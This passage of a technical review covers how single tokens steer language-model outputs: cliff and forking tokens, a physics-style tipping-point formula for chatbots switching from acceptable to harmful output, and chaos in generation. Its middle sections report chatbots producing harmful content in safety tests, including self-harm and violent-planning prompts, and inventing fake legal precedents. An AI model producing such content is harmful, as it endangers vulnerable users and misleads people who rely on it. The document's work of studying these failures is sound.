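The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test at the 95% level. In one AIME solution by Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34. The standard error is √(0.2139/64 + 0.2244/64) = 0.083, so the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.236. The drop of 0.35 is well above the threshold. The threshold ranges from 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the two rates.

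Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the 1,610 solutions. To test whether these tokens cause failures, they drew new rollouts of wrong solutions from just before and just after the first cliff token. In 21 GSM1K solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, 23% of the rollouts that started after the cliff token succeeded, compared with 60% of those that started before it. These rollouts were independent of the ones used to find the cliffs, so the difference is good evidence that single tokens caused much of the failure in this model.

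Of the 358 solutions with a cliff, 32.4% still ended in the correct answer. The AIME solution was one of them. It had a second cliff, from 0.44 to 0.16, before the model corrected its arithmetic. Neither cliff occurred at the miscalculation.

In 18 of 19 comparisons, restarting just before the first cliff also produced more correct answers than restarting just before Lin and colleagues' critical token. Ko and colleagues conclude that cliffs are an earlier stage of failure. However, the comparison somewhat favours cliffs, because a critical token may come so late that restarting just before it already has little chance of success.

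### Can a near-certain token be a cliff?

Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types:

- At a deterministic cliff, the model chose its top-ranked token with a probability above 99%.
- At an uncertain cliff, it also chose the top-ranked token, but with less certainty.
- At a sampled-off cliff, the random draw picked a token that did not rank first.

Between 38% and 82% of cliffs, depending on the model, were top-ranked tokens. Deterministic cliffs alone made up 9% in Llama-3.2-1B and 48% in Qwen3-8B. These figures appear to be a serious problem for the near-tie account. At a temperature of 1, a token with a probability of 99% leads the runner-up by at least 4.6 logits, so these deciding tokens would be far from a tie.

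But a token that the model was almost certain to choose cannot cause a large drop. If q is its probability, the success rate before it is an average over the possible choices:

success before = q × (success after this token) + (1 − q) × (success after the others)

Subtracting the success rate after this token gives

drop = (1 − q) × (success after the others − success after this token)

The drop can't exceed 1 − q, so the true drop at a deterministic cliff is below 0.01, but a measured drop must be at least 0.18 to count as a cliff. At least 99% of the rollouts that start before the token would include it anyway, so the two sets of rollouts are practically the same experiment. Almost all of the measured difference must be due to chance, unless the two sets differed in some technical way.

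Chance could easily produce that many false alarms. Where half of all rollouts succeed, two sets of 64 rollouts differ by enough to count as a cliff about 3 times in 1,000 even when nothing has really changed, and Ko and colleagues tested the tokens of 1,610 solutions one by one. They also report the types with a limit of 90% instead of 99%. The true drop at those tokens is below 0.1, which is still too small for a cliff. Applying these shares to each model's total implies that noise must have pushed about 245 of the 709 cliffs, or 35%, over the threshold.

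The new rollouts lead to the same conclusion. The table shows the share of deterministic cliffs in each model across all three benchmarks. It also shows how far the success rate fell at the first cliff in wrong MATH500 solutions when the team sampled again.

| Model | Deterministic share of cliffs | Drop in new rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 0.15 |
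| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 0.20 |

Every cliff originally had a drop of at least 0.18. The average drop shrank below that level in the Qwen and Gemma models, which had the most deterministic cliffs, but not in the Llama models. The arithmetic predicts this pattern if many of the Qwen and Gemma cliffs were false alarms, although the samples are small, with between 9 and 27 solutions per model.

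Qwen3-0.6B ranked the same token first as Qwen3-8B at 44 of the larger model's 46 deterministic cliffs. Ko and colleagues read this as a bias shared by the family, but two related models would also agree on ordinary tokens that are nearly certain. When the team trained models to prefer other tokens at cliffs, deterministic cliffs helped least. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K went from 82.2% to 82.1% with deterministic cliffs, 83.1% with sampled-off cliffs and 84.6% with uncertain ones. Ko and colleagues explain that a choice made with 99% certainty is hard to train away, but those choices may not have needed correcting.

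Sampled-off cliffs, where the sampled token was not the top-ranked one, have better support. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the sampled token with the top-ranked one raised the measured success rate in 15 of 17 cases. Uncertain cliffs can also be real, within the same limit. For a top-ranked token to cause a drop of 0.35, its probability q must be 0.65 or less. If a single rival has the remaining 0.35, the margin between the two tokens at a temperature of 1 is about 0.6. That is small, but wider than the margins at which rounding usually flips a token. A sampled-off token can be much less likely than the top-ranked token and still ruin a solution, though greedy decoding would never choose it.

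Bigelow and colleagues reported almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point at that token, and many of their strongest change points were at highly probable tokens. The limit implies that a highly probable token can't shift the outcome much by itself, so the change-point model may have placed some change points a few tokens away from the actual choice, or responded to noise.

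A near-certain token can still be decisive in another sense, which Ruan and colleagues measured by forcing the model to use a different token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability of the chosen token was 0.905 for critical tokens, which a solution can't do without, and 0.904 for the rest. The two other models they examined showed no consistent gap either, so critical tokens are not especially close to a tie with their alternatives. The model seldom replaces them on its own, which is why they rarely appear as drops in rollouts. They become important when an outside change, such as an edited prompt, leads the model to choose a different token.

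### Noise, cost and the choice of threshold

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested whether forks in general are noise, like so many cliffs. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model, on 100 multiple-choice questions. When they raised the number of rollouts to 1,000 for two of the questions, most of the jitter in the outcome curves disappeared, but a few sharp jumps remained.

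The jitter also shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rollouts, as expected from random sampling. Most of the fluctuation in curves based on 20 or 30 rollouts is therefore sampling noise, not evidence that the model is sensitive to every token. This weakens the 2024 description of GPT-3.5's behaviour as chaotic but supports the idea that there are a few real forks.

The computing required is a serious limitation. A 400-token solution with 64 rollouts at each position requires generating about 64 × 400² / 2, or 5.1 million, tokens, and doubling the length quadruples that number. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, about two and a half hours per solution. The evidence therefore comes mostly from small models, short texts and questions with a checkable answer.

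Testing fewer positions saves money but loses detail. When Ko and colleagues compared success rates only at every fourth token, they found 41% of the cliffs, and 40% of the stretches they flagged contained no cliff. They attribute the misses to success rates that fall and recover within a few tokens. False alarms among the original cliffs would also produce misses, because an unlucky estimate at a single position has no effect when that position is skipped.

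In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts needed by first locating jumps in the outcome, then pooling rollouts from neighbouring positions between those jumps. With 30 rollouts at every fourth token, this matched the accuracy of about 3.3 times as many rollouts without pooling. But at the largest forks, where the outcome shifted by more than 0.2 at once, the pooled estimates were slightly less accurate than the raw data.

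Ruan and colleagues' method takes far less compute because it needs only two greedy continuations per token. They labelled 1,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B in half an hour on eight processors. But the method tries each alternative only once, so a token can count as critical because of an unrelated mistake later in the continuation.

The number of deciding tokens depends heavily on the definition. Raising the fixed part of Ko and colleagues' threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the number of cliffs from 709 to 202, and values of 0.3 and 0.4 leave 120 and 80. The team rejected 0.2 because it missed tokens that seemed to be clear causes of failure, but it would also remove most of the false alarms, so the 202 are probably a more reliable set. Weak models also complicate the count, since more than half of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong solutions never reached a success rate of 0.18 and so could not contain a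 cliff. A count of cliffs is therefore a poor measure of how fragile a model is unless it accounts for how often the model could have succeeded.

### From deciding tokens to changed prompts

Most of these experiments keep the prompt fixed and change the answer. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Finding the Cracks*. They had a model solve a maths problem, reworded the problem without changing its numbers or logic, and placed the original solution after the new wording. At each position they checked whether the model's top-ranked token still matched the solution. Each mismatch is a flip caused by the prompt alone, because the preceding answer tokens are the same.

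In one experiment, 100 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong were reworded to see which tokens in its solutions would flip. The tokens that flipped were more likely than randomly chosen ones to be followed by rollouts that almost never succeeded, and replacing them corrected more solutions. In one case, rewording the problem changed "subtracting" to "winning", and the new continuation reached the right answer. Rewording can therefore expose some of the tokens that affect the outcome. Because all the original solutions were wrong, the experiment doesn't show how often a flip would spoil a correct one.

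## The view that competition for attention fixes the switch in advance

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, offer a theory of why a model might change course halfway through an answer although nothing outside it has changed. The near-tie account identifies positions where a switch is easy, and research on forking tokens identifies switches that matter, but neither explains such a change. In Johnson and Huo's theory, acceptable output can itself push a model towards unacceptable output. A short formula gives the number of acceptable outputs before the switch, which they call the tipping point, n*.

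*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* first derived the formula in April 2025, for a single attention mechanism, but did not test it on a trained model. Tests on trained models followed, notably in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, which Johnson and Huo released as a preprint in February 2026 and published in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October.

### One attention head and two kinds of output

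Attention compares vectors by taking their dot product, the same multiply-and-add operation that produces a logit. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel. A head compares the vector at the latest position with the vectors at all positions so far, uses softmax to turn the dot products into weights, and averages the vectors with these weights. Johnson and Huo call this weighted average the context vector, c.

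A trained head first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, assume that this has already been done. They also let one "effective" head stand for all the heads and layers of a model. In their theory, the next output is the candidate with the largest dot product with c, which amounts to greedy decoding.

The candidates can be single tokens, but in the tests they are phrases or sentences grouped by meaning, with one vector per group. B is acceptable output and D is unacceptable output. A is neutral content, such as the user's question, and C is anything else. For a question about the shape of the Earth, "round" and "it is not flat" belong to B, and "flat" and "it is not round" belong to D. The switch therefore happens where two meanings tie, c·B = c·D, which may not be where two tokens tie.

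### How acceptable output can bring on the switch

Suppose the prompt is A and the context vector c at first gives B the highest score. The text becomes AB, then ABB, and each new B moves c closer to the vector B. This can also raise c's dot product with D. If B·D is greater than B·B, each new B raises D's score by more than B's, so B's lead over D shrinks.

This requires D to be longer than B. B·B is the square of B's length, while B·D is B's length times the component of D along B, so B·D can exceed B·B only if that component is longer than B.

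The formula follows from adding up the weights. After n outputs of type B, the latest item is a B, so the head compares everything with B. An item P_i in the prompt gets a weight proportional to exp(P_i·B / T_eff), and each generated B gets one proportional to exp(B·B / T_eff). The lead of B over D, c·B − c·D, is then proportional to

Σ_i (P_i·B − P_i·D) exp(P_i·B / T_eff) − n (B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T_eff)

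The sum runs over all the items in the prompt and any earlier conversation. It measures how strongly they favour B, and it stays the same while the model generates Bs. The second part grows by an equal amount with each B. The two cancel at

n* = Σ_i (P_i·B − P_i·D) exp(P_i·B / T_eff) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T_eff)]

Rounding up gives the number of Bs before the first D. T_eff is an effective temperature that controls how strongly attention favours the closest matches. It comes from the model's design and is separate from the sampling temperature T.

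If the context favours D from the start, the output switches immediately and n* is 0. If the context favours B, the output switches to D later if B·D exceeds B·B, and otherwise never switches. After a switch, the output stays at D if D·D exceeds D·B, because each D then adds to D's lead.

### A worked example

The February preprint uses the two-dimensional vectors A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation is ACCA, with two versions of C. With T_eff = 1, each item affects B's lead as follows.

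| Item | Dot product with B | Dot product with D | Difference | Weight | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.377 | 0.1515 |
| C = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 1.174 | −0.1408 |
| C = (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.16 | −0.28 | 0.12 | 0.852 | 0.1023 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 1.896 | −0.1517 |

With C = (0.2, 0.2), the two Cs nearly cancel the two As:

n* = (2 × 0.1515 − 2 × 0.1408) / 0.1517 ≈ 0.14

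This rounds up to 1, so the output switches after a single B. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), the Cs add to B's lead:

n* = (2 × 0.1515 + 2 × 0.1023) / 0.1517 ≈ 3.3

This rounds up to 4. The next table follows the second case step by step.

| Bs generated so far | Share of attention on the prompt | c·B − c·D | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.114 | B |
| 1 | 70% | 0.056 | B |
| 2 | 54% | 0.025 | B |
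| 3 | 44% | 0.005 | B |
| 4 | 37% | −0.008 | D |

The *Jekyll-and-Hyde* preprint describes the cause as attention spreading ever more thinly. As the table shows, the prompt, which favours B, therefore loses influence as the answer gets longer.

The value of n* depends heavily on the exact vectors, because the formula divides by the small difference between B·D and B·B. For the prompt A alone, the vectors above give an n* of 1. In their 2025 paper, Johnson and Huo used A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). Each component is within 0.034 of the one above, yet n* is 3. Vectors estimated from a trained model could easily contain errors of that size.

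The calculation also assumes that only B and D compete. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) allows A as an output as well, with the same vectors and C = (−0.2, −0.2). The head then produces two As, six Bs and a D. The formula still works if the two new As count as part of the prompt, since ACCAAA gives 5.3, which rounds up to 6. But when applied to the original ACCA, it predicts D after four outputs instead of eight.

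Restrepo and colleagues use this example to explain how a chatbot might invent a court case while drafting a legal brief. A stands for the facts, B for sound legal argument, C for an unsettled legal question and D for a fabricated precedent. With the vectors they chose for this example, the unsettled question delays the fabrication. Without the two Cs, the prompt AA leads to D after only two Bs. This contradicts their description of the unsettled question as the main cause of the instability.

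### What "fixed in advance" means

The *Jekyll-and-Hyde* preprint describes the tipping point as "hard-wired" from the moment the model begins its response. With greedy decoding and identical arithmetic, that is true of everything a language model writes. The theory's more specific claim is that a few dot products are enough to calculate when the switch will happen, without generating the answer. This follows algebraically for the single head, but it has to be tested for a trained model, because the vector for a sentence depends on the surrounding text and successive Bs may not all have the same effect.

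The preprint applies the formula to whether users should be polite to chatbots. It assumes that the vectors of words such as "please" are at right angles to both B and D. Their dot products are then zero, so these words add nothing to the sum and cannot move the switch. The 2025 follow-up instead gives politeness as an example of content whose vector has a component along B and D and which changes the output. Neither paper measured the vectors of polite words in a trained model, and the theory alone can't show which assumption is right.

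### From one head to a whole network

The formula's biggest simplification is to treat a network with many layers as a single head. Johnson and Huo argue that the layers strengthen the competition between B and D. In their paper *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), the gaps between the competing dot products grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the second-to-last.

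In a companion paper from May, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) followed this growth in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They gave it a question about whether the Earth is flat and averaged the hidden states of the question's tokens at each layer. In the first few layers, this average had a slightly larger dot product with B than with D. It then turned towards D, and by the last layer the gap between the two dot products was 405 times as large as in the early layers. The gap grew at least 327-fold for three contested questions, but only 25-fold for "What is the capital of France?", with Paris and London as the competing answers.

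These measurements suggest that the network builds up the preference for D while it processes the question. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, which enlarges every dot product. The control question makes it less likely that length explains the whole increase. Still, a growing preference for D after one question doesn't show that a run of acceptable sentences would create such a preference, as the theory requires for a delayed switch.

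The May paper also tested the example vectors in a complete transformer block, with ten heads, normalisation and the other usual components. The simple head had switched at step 4. The block switched at step 5 in 40 of 50 random versions, and within 12 steps in all 50. However, each version used simple matrices with a little random noise added, so it began close to the simple head. The experiment therefore shows that the switch survives small complications, but not that it would survive with the matrices of a trained model.

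*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) replaces the single attention head with interactions among many tokens as they pass through the layers. In this account, the switch occurs when the model's state first crosses from one group of outputs to another.

### Timing tests on trained models

The February preprint tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters: GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from OpenAI, two Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, and two OPT models from Meta. Three of the questions could elicit unacceptable answers: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" A question about the capital of France served as a control.

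For each question, Johnson and Huo wrote six acceptable phrases, such as "The Earth is a sphere", and six unacceptable ones. They used the same phrases for every model. They ran each phrase through the model, averaged its tokens' hidden states at the second-to-last layer, and then averaged the results for each set of six to get B or D. To make a forecast, they let the model generate one token and averaged the hidden states of the lengthened text. If the dot product of that average with D was at least as large as its dot product with B, they forecast an immediate switch. Otherwise they used the formula.

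Press reports and the papers give several scores for these tests, depending on how many models they include and how they treat two cases in which the text was almost equally close to B and D.

| Test | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, three questions, without the two close cases | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| Seven models, three questions | 21 | 19 (90%) |
| Seven models, three questions, without the two close cases | 19 | 18 (95%) |
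| Six models, three questions, judged by the meaning of sentences | 18 | 16 (89%) |

The seventh model is Pythia-12B, which the May paper added. Nautilus gives the score of 19 out of 21 in its coverage of the *Patterns* article, while Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 out of 19. A forecast in the first three rows counts as correct if the formula put the switch in the right class, immediate or delayed, even if it was off by several sentences.

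Those three rows are weaker evidence than they appear. The preprint counts a switch as observed at the first step where the text's average vector has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. At the first generated token, this is the same test that produces a forecast of n* = 0, so the observation agrees with that forecast almost by construction, whatever the model has written.

The last row avoids this circularity. The models generated 704 sentences in answer to the four questions, and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, labeled each one acceptable or unacceptable. Human labels matched Claude's in every case. For the three contested questions, the forecast of whether the first sentence would be unacceptable was right in 16 of 18 cases.

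But the first sentence was unacceptable in 13 of the 18 cases, so a rule that always forecast an immediate switch would have scored 13. The formula caught all 13 immediate switches, and both its errors were false alarms. It beat the simple rule only in three cases, where it correctly forecast an acceptable first sentence. If the two methods were equally good, all three of the cases on which they differed would favour the formula one time in eight. The May paper calculates that chance would produce a score of 19 out of 21 only about once in 9,000 tries, but it compares the formula with a coin toss, which is a weak baseline when most switches are immediate. The cases also aren't independent, because the same three questions and sets of phrases were used with every model.

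Another difficulty is that the label D covered off-topic and degenerate sentences, such as endless repetition, as well as incorrect or harmful ones. Small models that haven't been trained as assistants often ramble, so many immediate "switches" may have been ordinary failures to answer. But the vector D came from coherent unacceptable claims, so an off-topic answer could count as confirming a prediction that the model would say the Earth is flat.

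Different phrases might also have reversed the forecast. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases on each side, the range of plausible values for the difference between A·D and A·B included zero for most combinations of model and question. They rely instead on agreement between the six models, which all leaned towards D on the Earth and vaccine questions. That agreement is encouraging, but models that learned from similar text could share the same bias in how they represent the phrases.

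### The thin evidence for delayed switches

Immediate switches do not test the theory's most distinctive claim, because they require only that the prompt already favours D, and many theories could allow for that. For a delayed switch, the acceptable output must itself push the model towards D. At most five of the 18 sentence-level cases could have been delayed switches, and some of those answers may never have become unacceptable.

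The first version of the February preprint also had a problem with delayed forecasts, because it calculated n* after scaling every vector to length 1. For vectors of equal length, B·D cannot exceed B·B, so acceptable output could not cause a switch. The formula still returned positive numbers because the numerator and denominator are both negative when the prompt favours D.

GPT-2's response to "Are vaccines dangerous?" illustrates this. The question was closer to D than to B, so the derivation implies an immediate switch, yet the preprint forecast a switch after four acceptable outputs. Under the derivation, four is the number of Bs needed to bring B level with D. GPT-2 did begin with acceptable content, but the derivation doesn't explain why. The May paper removes the contradiction by keeping the vectors at their full lengths. A convincing test would need many answers that start well and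 go wrong at different times, with a forecast of n* for each.

### The order of the questions

Johnson and Huo also claim that a conversation's history can control the switch. In the February preprint, GPT-2's answers to questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm changed between acceptable and unacceptable depending on earlier questions about the Earth's shape. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes another version, in which GPT-2 gave acceptable answers throughout when "Are vaccines bad?" came first and concerning ones when that question came last.

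The formula explains this only indirectly. It adds up a contribution from every item in the conversation, so the order of the items does not affect the total. Once the model has produced its first B, ACCA and CAAC give the same n*. Order can still matter in the theory because the model answers each question before it receives the next. A bad first answer becomes part of the context and favours D later, while a good one does not necessarily do so. Real transformers also encode the position of each token, which the formula leaves out, so order could matter for reasons unrelated to the competition between B and D.

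An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the intermediate answers fixed and changing only the order. The demonstration shows that GPT-2 is sensitive to its conversation history. It doesn't show how often the order changes an answer, or whether the formula would have predicted each change.

### Negation and the choice of models

Both errors in the sentence-level test involved negation. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" have opposite meanings but share most of their words, so averaging the hidden states of all the tokens gives similar vectors, and a correct denial can end up near D. This is a serious limitation for a safety tool, because a good answer to a dangerous question often repeats the dangerous idea to reject it. According to Nautilus, the formula also works best when one good answer and one bad answer dominate, and less well when several compete.

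The tests also used old models. Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield who was not involved in the research, told Live Science that reducing a huge system to one component was "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He also objected that the simplified model can't represent safety training, that Johnson and Huo had not tested the assistants people use, and that their results were not significant enough to support their conclusions.

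Johnson replied that the open models have the same mechanical blueprints as the most advanced systems, and that the study used fairly large models with billions of parameters. The first point justifies trying the formula on newer models, but a shared design doesn't mean that the vectors B and D lie in similar places. As for the second, only one of the seven models in the timing test, Pythia-12B, has billions of parameters. The other six have at most 410 million. The May paper also ran the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but to study sampling temperature, not to test forecasts of n*.

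Xing's objection about safety training may be too strong. Safety training changes a network's weights, so it would also change the vectors that Johnson and Huo extract from it. Johnson and Huo accept that this training alters the positions of B and D but argue that the competition remains. Researchers could check this by measuring n* in an open model before and after safety training. The timing tests provide little evidence on this because none of the seven models had been trained to refuse harmful requests.

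### Evidence from commercial chatbots

Johnson and Huo cite commercial chatbots as evidence that the mechanism operates in systems with safety training. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT-4o, 20 times each, and found harmful content in 53% of the 1,200 responses. The rate was 44% for prompts about self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders. Johnson and Huo match these results to their formula. For example, different topics would have different vectors and so different values of n*, and prompts near the boundary would sometimes get harmful answers and sometimes harmless ones.

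These findings are compatible with the theory, but they don't test it. Outsiders can't measure ChatGPT's internal vectors, so Johnson and Huo could not calculate n* for a prompt and compare it with the answer. Without measured vectors, the formula fits almost any rate of harmful content. An uneven safety filter would also produce different rates for different topics, and random sampling would produce different answers to the same prompt. In the May paper, Johnson and Huo calculated the preference for B or D in eight of the campaign group's case studies and reported the expected sign in all eight. But they used vectors from Pythia-12B, which can't be used to work out where ChatGPT's vectors lie.

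A second investigation by the same group tested ten chatbots with conversations that escalated towards planning a violent attack. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. If competition for attention occurs in all ten, it can't explain such a large difference on its own. Johnson and Huo attribute the variation to how companies train and deploy their systems. The formula would have to capture those differences through vectors that nobody outside the companies has measured.

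The May paper's largest data set contains 207,443 chatbot responses in 3,278 conversations, from chat logs collected at Stanford from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of an unacceptable response were higher when a larger share of the earlier conversation was unacceptable (odds ratio 4.7). They were 2.7 times as high when the user's preceding message was unacceptable. Conversation length had no clear effect, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots simply get worse as conversations get longer.

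Johnson and Huo argue that only an account like theirs predicts this ranking, because the first two ratios should be about equal if a conversation just stuck to a harmful topic. But one ratio describes a share of the conversation and the other a yes-or-no event, so their relative size depends on the units of measurement. Unacceptable responses would also cluster if users kept returning to a delusion, whatever happens inside the model. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the logs test what the theory implies about behaviour, not the geometry. They also present the result as confirming a forecast in an April 2025 preprint, although its main text deals with a single response to a single prompt.

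## The views that generation is chaotic or that it settles

Johnson and Huo try to calculate a switch before the answer begins. Other researchers study what happens to a small difference between two runs as the model keeps taking its own output as input. They treat generation as a dynamical system, a state with a rule that turns each state into the next. The state is the text so far, starting with the prompt, and each step adds one token.

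In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between the starting states of two runs grows until the runs no longer resemble each other. In a system that settles, such a difference usually dies out, because both runs approach the same resting state or repeating cycle. Studies of language models have found both behaviors, mostly under different conditions.

### How fast a difference grows

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a very small difference grows per step. If two runs start a distance d(0) apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

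d(t) = d(0) × exp(λt)

Suppose two runs start one millionth apart and λ is 0.1. Their distance reaches one when exp(0.1t) equals 1,000,000, so t = ln(1,000,000) / 0.1, or about 138 steps. Starting a thousand times closer would delay this by only 69 steps, so better measurements do little to extend forecasts of a chaotic system. If λ were −0.1, the same difference would shrink to a millionth of its size in 138 steps.

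The formula applies only while the difference is small, because the states of a chaotic system stay within limits and can't keep moving apart. A positive exponent over a short stretch doesn't establish chaos, since two runs can separate at first and later fall into a cycle. Researchers therefore also check that the motion doesn't start to repeat.

### The case for chaos

*Chaos in reason*, a July 2026 study by three physicists in Budapest, makes the most direct case that generation is chaotic. They added random noise to a prompt's token vectors and compared the resulting runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model under greedy decoding. The noise was just large enough to stand out from rounding errors and small enough to leave the first generated token unchanged.

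In about 90% of the pairs, the disturbance stayed hidden until the first divergence, when the distance between the runs jumped and soon reached its maximum. Before that, the distance had often been shrinking, so the exponent over that stretch was negative. The physicists interpret this sensitivity, and the fact that the hidden states stay bounded, as a sign of chaos.

They also compared the hidden states at all pairs of positions within a text. In the last layer, the states over short stretches of text resembled those over earlier stretches and then diverged from them, as happens in standard chaotic systems. But any text that returns to a topic or reuses a phrase could produce a similar pattern, so this is weaker evidence.

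To find the cause, the physicists measured how much each part of the network can stretch a small difference. In every layer, both attention and the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, can enlarge the difference. Normalisation counteracts some of this growth. The stretching doesn't necessarily accumulate across the whole network, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched. In these experiments, the difference grew in the first few layers, levelled off and shrank in the last ones.

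Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured this mismatch in Pythia-70M, a very small model. On a logarithmic scale, the untrained network stretched differences 67% as much as it would have if its layers' effects had lined up perfectly. After training, the figure was 36%.

The same caution applies to an earlier claim of chaos. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) calculated exponents from one layer to the next, not from one generated token to the next. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the length of the hidden vectors grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer at first and 1.08 later. They also report that small perturbations substantially affect the model's reasoning, and conclude that language models are chaotic. But two vectors can both get longer without moving apart in direction,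 and 40 layers are too few for a growth rate to become steady.

A more informative experiment in *Chaos in reason* limited how far back attention could reach. With a window of one token, nothing could carry the disturbance forward, so the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium-sized windows, the disturbed prompt dropped out of reach before any token changed, so the texts stayed identical. With large windows, which kept the prompt in reach, the runs diverged consistently, but later than with very small windows.

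The physicists conclude that attention carries the growing disturbance. The results with medium-sized windows also suggest a less chaotic explanation. If the difference grew by itself from step to step, it should have continued after the prompt left the attention window, because the hidden states of later tokens would already have contained it. The effect seems to have depended on the model reading the disturbed prompt repeatedly. If so, the first divergence may be the first position where the margin between the top two tokens is too small to withstand a disturbance of roughly constant size, as in the near-tie account.

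These explanations predict different delays when the disturbance is ten times smaller. If generation is chaotic with λ = 0.1, the first divergence should come about 23 steps later. If divergence depends on near-ties, about a tenth as many positions should be vulnerable, so the first divergence should take roughly ten times as long. The main experiments used disturbances that differed in size by no more than a factor of two, which is too narrow a range to distinguish the explanations.

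### Why tokens make the exponent hard to define

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast arbitrarily small differences grow, but two tokens are either the same or different. If greedy decoding meets no exact ties, a small enough change to the prompt's vectors leaves every token in a text of a given length unchanged. The difference in tokens is then zero, so it has no growth rate. A slightly larger change can flip a token, which takes the difference from zero to a substantial value in a single step.

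The growth rate from fitting an exponential curve to such a jump depends on when the jump happens. Suppose a hidden difference of one millionth stays constant until the tokens first differ and then jumps to one. The average growth rate is 13.8 / 100 = 0.138 if the jump happens at step 100, and 0.069 if it happens at step 200. Neither rate describes steady growth, because all the growth happens in one step.

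The physicists in Budapest had this problem. Exponential curves fitted their data poorly, and they acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. They recommend counting the tokens before the first divergence instead. The distance grew more smoothly when they compared whole sentences, but they attribute the smoothness to averaging over many tokens.

Farid's November 2026 review of about 200 papers makes a similar distinction. Farid classes the divergence of nearby generations as measured but reports that nobody has measured the exponent of generation itself, λ. Measuring it would show how quickly an early error spoils later text, since an error of size δ would grow to about δ × exp(λK) after K more tokens. The number of independent directions in which a difference can grow is also unknown. Farid still considers it a conjecture that some prompts lead into loops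 and others do not, like starting points on either side of a watershed.

### The case for settling

Greedy decoding must eventually repeat itself if the model reads only a limited number of recent tokens. Suppose it reads the last three tokens and its vocabulary has two. There are 2^3 = 8 possible windows, and each leads to exactly one next window. A window must therefore repeat by the ninth, and the text cycles from then on.

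This limit is too large to be useful in practice. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, as in the Budapest experiments, there are about 10^16,000 possible windows. The argument also doesn't cover ordinary generation, in which the context keeps growing. Farid points out that such a text gets longer at every step, so it never returns to an earlier state, although its recent part can repeat.

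Small models fall into loops quickly. Farid gave GPT-2 and Pythia-160M the same 40 prompts and greedily decoded 320 tokens for each prompt. In both models, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, and the repeated passage was typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

Repetition also reinforces itself, because each repeat adds another copy of the passage to the context, which makes the model more likely to produce it again. Farid credits this finding to earlier work by Xu and colleagues. In Farid's GPT-2 loops, the median of the smallest top-two margin per cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. The half-margin condition implies that a disturbance would have to change some logit by at least 0.18 to break a typical loop in its second cycle, and by at least 1.8 in its twentieth. The margins eventually level off as the hidden states at matching points of successive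 cycles become nearly identical.

Newer models may settle without repeating themselves exactly. Farid ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on 18 school maths problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. None of its reasoning texts ended in an exact loop, but at a temperature of 0.2 the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 texts reached the limit without an answer. This repetition is also a kind of settling, but a search for repeated strings would miss it.

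Repeated paraphrasing is another example. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, took 450 opening sentences from three text collections and had four models rephrase each one 50 times. In each round, the model received only the instruction and its previous output. With greedy decoding, the sentences usually reached a fixed wording or a short cycle after a few rounds. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama-3.1-8B alternated between two other wordings of the same sentence.

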